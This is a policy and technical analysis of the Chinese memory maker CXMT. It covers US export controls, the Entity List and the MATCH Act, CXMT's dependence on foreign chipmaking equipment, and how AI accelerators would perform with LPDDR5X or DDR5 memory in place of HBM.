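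Many of the tools in a memory factory come from Japan or Europe, and an ordinary listing covers foreign goods only in certain cases, such as when they contain enough American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can also need an American licence if its maker used American technology or software, or a factory that depends on American equipment. Commerce decides for each listed company whether a version of this rule applies.

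The effect on CXMT would depend heavily on how that version is worded. In December 2024 Commerce wrote a version for a group of Chinese chip factories. It covers foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempts exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. If CXMT's entry used the same version, its Japanese and Dutch suppliers could keep selling to it much as before, subject to their own governments' rules.

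CXMT's corporate structure raises another problem. An Entity List entry normally applies only to the companies it names. In September 2025 Commerce issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended each listing to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule for a year that November. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. (The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of Commerce that runs export controls.)

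Even if the Affiliates Rule returned, it might miss some of CXMT's factories. The rule is based on ownership, not control, and CXMT controls two of its factory subsidiaries through voting agreements while taking well under half of their profits. If CXMT's ownership stakes match its share of the profits, listing the parent company would leave both subsidiaries free to import. Commerce could solve this by naming each subsidiary, as it did with Megaspeed's Thai company.

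The Entity List has affected two other Chinese memory makers differently. The Commerce Department added Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, before its DRAM factory had reached volume production. American suppliers withdrew their engineers and the project stalled. The department added YMTC in December 2022, when the company already had a working factory and a product, and YMTC has continued to expand. CXMT's position today is much closer to YMTC's. A listing would probably do more to slow CXMT's new factories than to stop its existing ones, although that depends on how many foreign parts and tools it can replace.

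### How CXMT stayed off the Entity List

In December 2024 the Biden administration added more than 140 Chinese chipmakers and equipment manufacturers to the Entity List and restricted sales of HBM to China. It left out CXMT, the Chinese company with the best chance of making HBM domestically. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says one aim of the package was to protect American companies' revenue by letting them continue to sell less advanced technology to China. That may partly explain why CXMT was left out, since it was a large and growing buyer of equipment. A month later, still under Biden, the Pentagon named CXMT a military company.

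In a letter of 12 May 2025, published by Senator Schumer's office (2025), Senators James Risch, Chuck Schumer, Mike Crapo and Elizabeth Warren, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to add CXMT to the Entity List and apply the foreign direct product rule to it. They considered the rule essential because without it CXMT could keep using foreign technology to advance.

The senators' case was about HBM. They cited estimates that CXMT was three years behind the leaders and would be producing HBM3 by early 2026 and HBM3E shortly afterwards. That forecast proved too early. They did not mention DDR5 or LPDDR5X, CXMT's main products.

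The senators also cited Huawei as proof that listings work, but its example only partly supports them. Huawei lost access to TSMC's best manufacturing and its phone business suffered badly, yet it still designs China's leading AI chips.

Commerce was already considering CXMT for the Entity List when the senators wrote, and that same day Washington and Beijing announced a 90-day truce in their tariff war. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides on additions to the list. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the committee approved CXMT during 2025, along with the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that Commerce did not publish the entries.

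Reuters' sources attribute the delay to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. They say he has tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay but said it uses many enforcement tools every day.

The sources are anonymous, but the public record fits their account. By mid-June 2026, Commerce had added no company from any country to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The backlog also included suppliers of parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and dozens of companies that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. CXMT therefore seems to have benefited from a general freeze rather than a decision about its own case. Reuters did not report whether the entry the committee approved would invoke the foreign direct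 product rule.

In February 2026 the Pentagon published a notice that would have removed CXMT from the Section 1260H list, then withdrew the notice the same day. It confirmed the designation in June. DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) describes YMTC and CXMT as having "returned" to the list.

China responded to the June update on 22 June, when its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American firms. Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are part of the small American industry trying to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths. A ministry spokesperson said the ban was a response to the Pentagon's addition of more Chinese companies to its list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). On the same day, the finance ministry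 restricted 46 American firms' access to Chinese government procurement, according to South China Morning Post's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list, restricts 46 others* (2026).

Both governments decided in November to extend the truce briefly. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extended suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the trade talks. China suspended its own measures against certain American companies for two more months from 10 November, citing the same round of consultations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Both suspensions end around 10 January 2027, so the question of listing Chinese companies may well come up again then.

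Three days after the extension took effect, Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick asking him to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology (Reuters, *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*, 2026). Later that month, Commerce added the seven companies of the Megaspeed group to the Entity List, but none is in mainland China.

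### CXMT's suit against the Pentagon

CXMT sued the Defense Department in a federal court in Washington on 28 August 2026 to overturn its designation as a Chinese military company. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), the company calls the decision arbitrary and unsupported by the evidence, and says the Pentagon violated its right to due process. CXMT had spent more than a year giving the department information in the hope of getting off the list. It also argues that the Pentagon never adequately explained why it published a removal notice in February and relisted the company in June.

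CXMT says it designs and sells DRAM for civilian and commercial use and has no affiliation with the Chinese military. Its chips follow the public specifications of JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards. Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* says that Chinese military computers may well contain CXMT memory, but that this would not make the company a direct supplier to the armed forces.

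In June, the Pentagon classified CXMT as affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and, indirectly, with the commission that holds the central government's stakes in state-owned companies. The statute counts affiliation with the ministry, including through research projects, as one way of contributing to China's defence industry. This reasoning does not depend on where the chips go, so CXMT could not refute it by proving that every chip it sells is an ordinary civilian part.

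CXMT's state shareholders plainly link it to the Chinese state, but it is less clear how close a link must be before the Pentagon can legally call a company military. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, says in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) that CXMT's lawsuit will test whether such broad ties are enough. He thinks recent rulings involving the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec show that judges will examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief. However, a federal judge upheld the designations of both Hesai and DJI in 2025.

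A victory would mainly improve CXMT's reputation with foreign customers, which matters because the company hopes to enter the American market eventually. The ban on federal purchases would still begin in December 2027, because Section 5949 names CXMT in the text of the law. Commerce could also still publish the Entity List entry, because its committee works under a different statute.

### Should Commerce list it?

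People who want CXMT on the Entity List make two arguments. The first is that a listing would hamper its work on HBM, along with the ordinary DRAM production that pays for it. HBM is the component that China's AI chip designers find hardest to get, and CXMT is the most likely domestic source. The second argument concerns trade policy's influence on listings. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the long gap in new listings showed trade policy "overshadowing" a critical national security tool.

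Lawmakers also worry about dependence on China. In July 2026, members of Congress asked Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory chips and to press allies to do the same, because they were alarmed that Apple and other American companies wanted to buy from Chinese memory makers (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). TechNews's *美國會議員籲川普政府，禁止美企採購中國記憶體晶片* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the call to the chair of the House committee on competition with China, who feared that the United States would come to rely on China for key components of AI infrastructure.

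These aims call for different measures, an import ban and an Entity List entry, and Cotton asked for both. An import ban would keep CXMT's chips out of American products, but it would do little to slow the company's HBM work, because CXMT can already sell its entire output in China. An Entity List entry would restrict CXMT's supplies but leave Americans free to buy its memory.

The main argument against adding CXMT to the Entity List is that China would retaliate. American carmakers, defence contractors and chip companies need Chinese rare earths, and China has shown that it will restrict supplies in a dispute. The Section 1260H list has no effect on what CXMT can import, yet the June update led China to cut off ten American firms from its dual-use exports. An Entity List entry for China's largest DRAM maker would do much more damage to Chinese industry, so China would probably respond more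 strongly. However, the truce survived the June update, so the United States can evidently take some action against Chinese companies without ending it.

The memory shortage has given some American companies a stake in CXMT's future. Apple, Dell and HP have been evaluating its memory, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026). Apple also asked the US government for assurances that CXMT would not be sanctioned in the future. The unpublished entry may therefore already be losing CXMT some business, since a phone maker that designs a part into its phones needs to know it can keep working with the supplier. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that geopolitics makes American companies hesitant, but that interest in CXMT is definitely increasing (*Amid a global memory chip supply crunch, is China the answer?*, 2026).

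Buyers have few short-term alternatives. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the American market in volume, and their new factories are several years from opening, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* proposes a compromise in which American companies would use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. This would free other suppliers' chips for products sold elsewhere and limit American dependence on Chinese memory.

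The relief would be modest under any of these policies, because CXMT has little memory to spare for American buyers. But a listing could affect American prices even if no American company bought from CXMT. If the listing delayed CXMT's new factories, Chinese phone and server makers would have to buy more from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, competing with other buyers.

### No duty to report

The dispute is about what CXMT may buy and who may buy from it. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to know where CXMT's memory goes, and most of it never leaves China. Section 5949 will give federal suppliers a reason to trace CXMT chips, but only in the products they sell to the US government. The Entity List deals with goods going to CXMT. None of these measures applies to a delivery of DDR5 modules from Hefei to a Chinese data centre.

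Under US export controls, American officials sometimes make end-use checks in China, with the Chinese government's cooperation, to confirm that US goods are where the exporter said they would be. An official visiting CXMT might count etching machines but would have no right to see the shipping records for finished memory. CXMT volunteered the information it gave the Pentagon, in order to get off a list. No US measure requires CXMT to report which Chinese customers receive its memory or how much each gets.

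## Can CXMT keep producing without foreign equipment?

CXMT could probably maintain its current output for some time if foreign companies stopped selling it machines. It would struggle to expand, because no Chinese company yet sells a proven replacement for the immersion lithography scanner. Losing foreign repairs and spare parts would hurt more, because it would affect factories already running. Foreign suppliers' sales records are also some of the best outside evidence of how much memory CXMT can make, so they matter to anyone monitoring an AI agreement.

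### The machines in a DRAM factory

A DRAM wafer goes through hundreds of steps, most of which repeat a short cycle. A deposition machine lays down a thin film. A lithography scanner projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the film. Other machines clean and polish the wafer, and inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. The American company KLA is the leading maker of inspection machines.

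The world market shares in this table come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Machine | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese share of world market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US), Ebara (Japan) | Hwatsing | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura | 10.2% |
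| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Piotech, Naura | 9.8% |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | SMEE | 0.2% |

Chinese toolmakers sell mainly to Chinese factories, so they matter more at home than these figures suggest. They made about 35% of the tools installed at factories in China in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. CXMT's share could be higher or lower. The flash-memory maker YMTC, which has been on the Entity List since 2022, plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth flash factory from Chinese suppliers, according to Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. But its advanced flash still depends on foreign tools, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

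CXMT has close ties to Chinese suppliers. AMEC, Piotech and two materials companies, ESWIN Materials and Anji, bought shares in its stock-market listing as strategic investors, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). The newsletter writer leonliao says Chinese suppliers are gaining ground fastest in polishing, cleaning, etching and thin-film deposition.

A Chinese industry association told Yicai Global that dozens of domestic firms are developing and making key equipment for every process (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). These firms appear to have customers, since nine of the ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, though profit margins mostly did not keep up (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in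 margins*).

China is less able to supply its own equipment for the most demanding work. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) estimated that China could meet about 15% of its own needs in advanced etching and 5% to 10% in deposition. One of the hardest etching jobs in DRAM is cutting the holes for the capacitors, which in recent generations may be 60 times as deep as they are wide. Zakaria thinks Chinese etching machines are close to good enough, but warns that manufacturers may exaggerate what their machines can do.

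### Small features without EUV

The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. CXMT has to use immersion scanners, which work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

The finest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, is 1.35 on an immersion scanner. The factor *k* depends on the process and in practice goes down to about 0.27, which gives a limit of about 39 nanometres. CXMT's G4 process has an active-area half-pitch of 14.9 nanometres, and the company gives 11.95 nanometres for G5.

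Memory makers use multiple patterning to make lines closer together than the scanner can print. They print a set of lines at a spacing the scanner can print, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the lines' side walls. Then they remove the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pattern is twice as dense. Doing this once reduces the half-pitch to about 19 nanometres, which is too coarse for G4. Doing it twice, called quadruple patterning, reduces it to just under 10 nanometres, which is fine enough for both G4 and G5.

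The technique works best on regular lines. According to Zakaria, the hardest features are two sets of tiny contacts, one joining the cells to the bitlines and the other joining them to the capacitors. The contacts have to land on the right spot without touching the buried wordline, and the space for them shrinks with each generation.

Each extra round of patterning adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, which create more chances to ruin a wafer. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV cuts the number of process steps by 20% to 30% on advanced generations and raises yield by 3% to 5%. A factory without EUV would therefore need 25% to 43% more steps than one with it, and would finish fewer wafers unless it bought more machines.

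Micron made DRAM without EUV through its 1b generation and introduced EUV for a single layer in 1c. Zakaria expects CXMT to get about as far without EUV and then stall at 1c. Before CXMT put G5 into production, Wang and colleagues judged that it could be made without EUV but expected fabrication and design to get harder.

None of this prevents CXMT from making DDR5 and LPDDR5X in bulk on G4 or G5.

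### What counts as advanced DRAM

The United States requires a licence to export the most advanced chipmaking machines to any destination in China. It requires one for a much wider range of goods only when the exporter knows they will go to a factory that makes "advanced-node" chips. Whether this wider control applies to CXMT depends on how the Commerce Department defines advanced DRAM.

In October 2022 the US export-control definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), CXMT reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside the limit. Half-pitch is open to dispute because a memory cell has several different spacings. In December 2024 the Commerce Department replaced it with limits based on cell area and gigabits per square millimetre of die, and it tightened both limits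 in January 2025.

| Version of the rule | Cell area below | Or density above | Does CXMT's G4 die count as advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.0019 µm² | 0.288 Gb/mm² | No |
| January 2025 | 0.0026 µm² | 0.20 Gb/mm² | Yes |

TechInsights measured a G4 cell at about 0.0020 square micrometres, and the G4 DDR5 die holds 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. CXMT's main process therefore fell just outside the December rule, but the January revision covered it six weeks later. Commerce also added a third test for HBM dies, which is whether a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

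If G5 fits 50% more dies on a wafer, its density is around 0.36, which would have exceeded even the December limit. CXMT's older G3 die, at 0.179, is below the density limit, but its cells would also have to measure at least 0.0026 square micrometres to fall outside the definition.

American companies legally need a licence to supply almost anything to a factory making G4 memory, but the control has had gaps. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, YMTC and other Chinese firms deceived exporters by using shell companies and partners to get American equipment. In September 2025, eight months after the revision, the Congressional Research Service still described CXMT as able to buy American chipmaking equipment. An Entity List entry for CXMT would be simpler to enforce because it would apply whatever a given factory makes.

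The December rule also restricted more equipment. Government sources told CSIS that the country-wide limit on scanners would start at the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i, which left some older immersion models outside it. Commerce restricted other machines to make multiple patterning harder. Officials said this would work best if allies adopted the same limits.

### Allied controls and the MATCH Act

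Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for the NXT:2000i and newer scanners that September, and added two older immersion models a year later. But both countries still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, including types they would no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at advanced factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

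The MATCH Act would close that gap. The House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give allies 240 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 60-day extension. If they did not, Commerce would have to impose the controls itself, using the American technology inside foreign machines as its legal basis. The bill's definition of servicing covers repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The Senate version would allow 150 days and name all of CXMT's facilities as covered, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026).

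The House text applies to CXMT less directly. It covers facilities of the companies named in Section 5949 if American end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026, and it cites the January 2025 rule as an example of such a control. The revised DRAM definition could therefore help determine whether CXMT loses Dutch and Japanese servicing.

Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed cryogenic etching machines from a country-wide ban, leaving only immersion scanners covered. The House text would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, which both have such factories, could still have trouble getting machines to expand or upgrade them, although both would gain if the law slowed CXMT (고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*).

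The bill is now close to passing. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and they expected to release the text within days (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The final wording on servicing will affect CXMT's current output more than any other part of the bill.

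### If foreign suppliers stopped

A ban covering only new machines would barely reduce CXMT's present output of about 5 exabytes a year. The effect would appear over the following years, as new buildings stood partly empty. CXMT is aiming for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*). Without more imported scanners, it would depend on any it had stockpiled. It could still get more memory from each wafer by converting lines to G5, but that also requires more etching and deposition equipment.

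Losing spare parts and servicing would begin to reduce output within months. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would be inoperable within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Huawei's existing scanners could be obsolete within a few years.

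ChinaTalk doubts that factories would stop abruptly. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts are a bigger problem, especially the lasers that produce a scanner's light, because they wear out. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply the lasers now, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead. YMTC has kept running without its American suppliers, but it could still get Dutch and Japanese support.

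A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden halt. CXMT could take parts from some scanners to keep others running, and use poorly adjusted machines for less important layers. Even if scanners were the bottleneck and a fifth of them stopped, CXMT would still produce about 4 exabytes of memory a year, down from 5.

CXMT would feel the loss of foreign consumables soonest, because a factory uses them every day. It already gets some locally. A plant on its Hefei site supplies most of its bulk gases, according to Wang and colleagues, and its investors ESWIN Materials and Anji make silicon wafers and polishing fluids. Photoresist for immersion lithography is harder to replace. Japanese companies make most of it, and it degrades in storage, so CXMT cannot stockpile enough to last many years. A complete cut-off could stop advanced lines within months unless Chinese photoresist worked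 well enough, and switching would probably lower yields at first. The House text might cover some of these materials, since it applies to any item that is or can be made subject to American export rules.

### Can China build its own immersion scanner?

Etching and deposition machines already have Chinese substitutes, so whether CXMT can do without foreign equipment in the long run depends mostly on lithography. Optimists point to recent progress. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. In late July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), The Information reported that an unnamed Chinese company had started manufacturing an immersion lithography machine. Citrini's forecast that lithography will stop limiting Chinese DRAM after 2028 depends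 on efforts like these succeeding.

Sceptics can point out that little Chinese lithography equipment has reached a production line. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on immersion lithography for years, but production use of its SSA/800-10W scanner remains unconfirmed, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies had 0.2% of the world lithography market in 2025. Even a scanner that works must also expose thousands of wafers a day, month after month, while placing each layer within a few nanometres of the last. According to ChinaTalk, advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years if ASML's machines there stopped working.

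The sceptics have the better case for the next two or three years. However, a Chinese scanner could be useful to CXMT without matching ASML's best. Many layers of a DRAM die have fairly coarse patterns. If a domestic machine could print those, CXMT could reserve its imported scanners for the difficult layers and process more wafers without importing more scanners.

### What equipment sales reveal

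Because every wafer passes through an immersion scanner many times, the number of scanners limits production. A scanner that exposed 250 wafers an hour and ran 80% of the time would make 144,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each DRAM wafer needs 20 exposures, one such scanner can support 7,200 wafers a month, and a company processing 300,000 would need about 42 scanners. Real figures vary by model and process, but an outsider with ASML's and Nikon's delivery records could make a good estimate of the limit.

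Service records would also show whether a machine is still where the supplier delivered it. Lasers wear out with use, so orders for new ones indicate how heavily the machine is used. The MATCH Act would therefore make monitoring harder, because if Dutch and Japanese engineers left CXMT's factories, foreign governments would lose people who know which machines are running.

Shell companies already make the sales records less reliable, and each domestic machine that replaces an imported one removes another entry from them. Lithography machines will probably remain visible in the records longest, because China imports almost all of its scanners. But on the same assumptions, one uncounted Chinese scanner would let CXMT make about 0.14 exabytes of unrecorded G4 memory a year, nearly 3% of its present output, and ten would let it make the equivalent of more than a quarter of that output.

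## How well do AI accelerators work with LPDDR5X or DDR5?

Unrecorded memory from CXMT would matter to an AI agreement only if accelerators ran well enough with it. An accelerator with LPDDR5X could probably run at close to its normal speed during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, although nobody appears to have published a test. When generating text for a single user, it would run at about a twelfth of the speed of a recent HBM accelerator. DDR5 needs far more power for the same bandwidth, so it makes more sense as secondary memory alongside the main memory.

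### Calculating bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can read or write each second:

bandwidth = transfers per second × bus width in bits ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth is the transfer rate multiplied by the bus width, which is the number of data lines between processor and memory. A 512-bit LPDDR5X bus, eight times as wide as the one in a typical phone, moves 64 bytes per transfer (512 divided by eight). At 10,667 million transfers a second, its bandwidth is 683 GB/s. With the grade that CXMT already mass-produces, which runs at 9,600 million transfers a second, the same bus would reach 614 GB/s.

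| Memory | Bus width (bits) | Million transfers per second | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DDR5 channel | 64 | 6,400 | 51 |
| One DDR5 channel, CXMT's fastest | 64 | 8,000 | 64 |
| Wide LPDDR5X bus | 512 | 10,667 | 683 |
| One HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9,800 | 1,254 |
| AMD MI350X, with eight HBM3E stacks | 8,192 | About 8,000 | About 8,000 |

AMD lists its MI350X, a 2025 design, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The newest accelerators use HBM4, which provides about 2 TB/s per stack, so eight stacks would provide about 16 TB/s.

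A designer could match the MI350X's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s with commodity memory by adding more data lines. That would take about 6,000 lines of LPDDR5X, or 125 channels of CXMT's fastest DDR5. But room for so many connections is limited, and commodity memory would also use more power. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, give rough power figures for several types of memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Based on these figures, delivering 8 TB/s would take about 195 watts with HBM4, 470 with LPDDR5 and 1,900 with DDR5.

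### When bandwidth limits speed

An accelerator can fetch data for the next calculation while it works on the current one, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Calculating takes the number of operations divided by the processor's peak speed. Fetching takes the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. Calculating is therefore the slower of the two when

operations ÷ bytes > peak speed ÷ bandwidth

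The right-hand side is the accelerator's break-even ratio. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, so it breaks even at 295 operations per byte. With the 683 GB/s bus instead, the same processor would need 1,448 operations per byte to stay busy.

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a batch has *B* tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by *D* numbers, and the model multiplies them by a matrix of *D* × *F* weights. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2*BDF* operations. At two bytes per number, the processor reads 2*DF* bytes of weights and 2*BD* bytes of inputs, and writes 2*BF* bytes of results. Dividing operations by bytes gives

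*BDF* ÷ (*BD* + *DF* + *BF*)

When *B* is much smaller than *D* and *F*, this is nearly *B*. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, concludes from this that, at 16-bit precision, the operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens that share one reading of the weights. An H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to reach its full computing speed, and with LPDDR5X it would need about 1,450 or somewhat more. A model that writes one token at a time for one user processes only one token per reading.

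### Pretraining

Training batches are much larger than that. In one of the textbook's examples, 128 GPUs share 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. For a weight matrix of 8,192 by 28,672, a size found in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the full formula gives about 4,600 operations per byte. This is more than three times what an H100 with LPDDR5X would need.

The formula assumes that the processor reads each number only once. Real processors split a large multiplication into blocks and have to read the same inputs again for different blocks. For a square block of results, the ratio is half the length of its side, so reaching 1,448 takes blocks of about 2,900 by 2,900. At four bytes per partial result, such a block fills 34 megabytes of on-chip memory. An H100 with its own HBM needs blocks only a fifth as long, which fill 1.4 megabytes. A chip designed for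 LPDDR5X would therefore need a large on-chip memory. This is plausible, since Intel's LPDDR5X accelerator, Crescent Island, has a 32-megabyte cache. With a quarter of the on-chip memory, the block's side would halve, and so would the processor's speed.

Models also do simpler steps between matrix multiplications, such as adding or rescaling lists of numbers, and these steps reuse almost none of the data they read. Training a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers takes about 5 billion operations per token in each layer, which an H100 at half its peak speed finishes in 10.4 microseconds. If the simpler steps move 60 lists of 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, or about a megabyte, they add 0.3 microseconds with the H100's own memory and 1.4 with LPDDR5X. Training would then be about 11% slower overall with LPDDR5X. On that estimate, 1,600 H100-equivalents working at 16-bit precision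 would take about 16 days, instead of about 15, to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations.

Many recent models are harder to train on slow memory because they use a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3, for example, divides most of each layer into 256 parts called experts and sends each token to eight of them. Each expert processes only one token in 32 on average, so a batch would need about 46,000 tokens to give each expert 1,448. Engineers can restore the reuse by placing different experts on different chips and sending each chip the tokens meant for its experts, but this increases network traffic.

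### Memory capacity and the network

Training needs memory for much more than the weights. Adam, a common method for updating weights, keeps two running averages per weight. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* counts ten bytes per parameter, two for the weight and eight for the averages. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 700 gigabytes, or the memory of nine H100s, before it has processed any text.

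Engineers usually split this data across the cluster, so each chip's share in a 1,000-chip cluster would be 0.7 gigabytes. Training uses the averages only once per step, which typically lasts seconds, and a single DDR5 channel could read that share in 14 milliseconds. DDR5 could therefore hold the optimiser's data while faster memory handled the rest of the work.

Activations, the intermediate results of each layer, take up more room. The system has to keep them until it works backwards through the layers to calculate the corrections to the weights. If a chip saved only the input to each layer, 16,000 tokens of the model above would need about 21 gigabytes. The chip would then have to recalculate the other activations, which adds roughly a third to the operations. A chip with several hundred gigabytes of LPDDR can save more activations and recalculate fewer, which could make up for some of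 the time lost to low bandwidth.

LPDDR accelerators also tend to have slower processors, so a cluster would need more of them. In the simplest arrangement, each chip trains on its own share of the batch and then combines its corrections with the other chips' corrections. The amount each chip sends depends on the size of the model, not its share of the batch, so four times as many chips create four times as much total traffic.

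According to the textbook, this traffic slows training unless each chip's share of the batch, in tokens, exceeds the chip's peak speed divided by the bandwidth of its network link. For Google's TPU v5p, the threshold is 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the chip uses its links in all three directions. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the threshold for the whole batch, which is the cluster's total peak speed divided by the bandwidth of one link. Replacing each chip with four that are each a quarter as fast doesn't change this threshold if every slower chip has an equally fast link.

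Cheaper accelerators often have slower links, though. Crescent Island has a standard PCIe 5.0 connection that carries about 128 GB/s, counting both directions. At that speed, a cluster of 1,600 H100-equivalents would need batches of over 12 million tokens, compared with fewer than 2 million with the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's H100. The textbook uses a batch of 16 million tokens in an example based on Llama 3 70B, which could keep about 2,000 H100-equivalents busy at 128 GB/s. More elaborate ways of dividing the model could raise this limit, but the network might well restrict a large LPDDR cluster before its memory did.

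### Writing text

A language model processes a prompt all at once in a stage called prefill, which resembles training. It then generates its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decoding. Each new token depends on the one before, so the accelerator has to read the weights again for every token.

Suppose the model reads 70 gigabytes of weights per token, as a 70-billion-parameter model does with one byte per weight. For a single user, dividing bandwidth by 70 gigabytes gives the highest possible speed:

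| Bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 51 GB/s (one DDR5 channel) | 0.7 |
| 683 GB/s (512-bit LPDDR5X) | 9.8 |
| 3.35 TB/s (H100) | 48 |
| 8 TB/s (MI350X) | 114 |

Ten tokens are about seven English words, so a person could chat comfortably with the LPDDR5X system. The wait would be tiresome with models that reason at length before answering. A 20,000-token chain of reasoning would take 34 minutes, compared with three minutes on the MI350X.

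Companies get more from each reading of the weights by serving many users together. But each user has their own key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that the model reads to generate each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that this cache takes 1.3 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B after about 4,000 tokens, and 43 gigabytes after 128,000. Users can't share these caches, so adding users doesn't make reading them more efficient.

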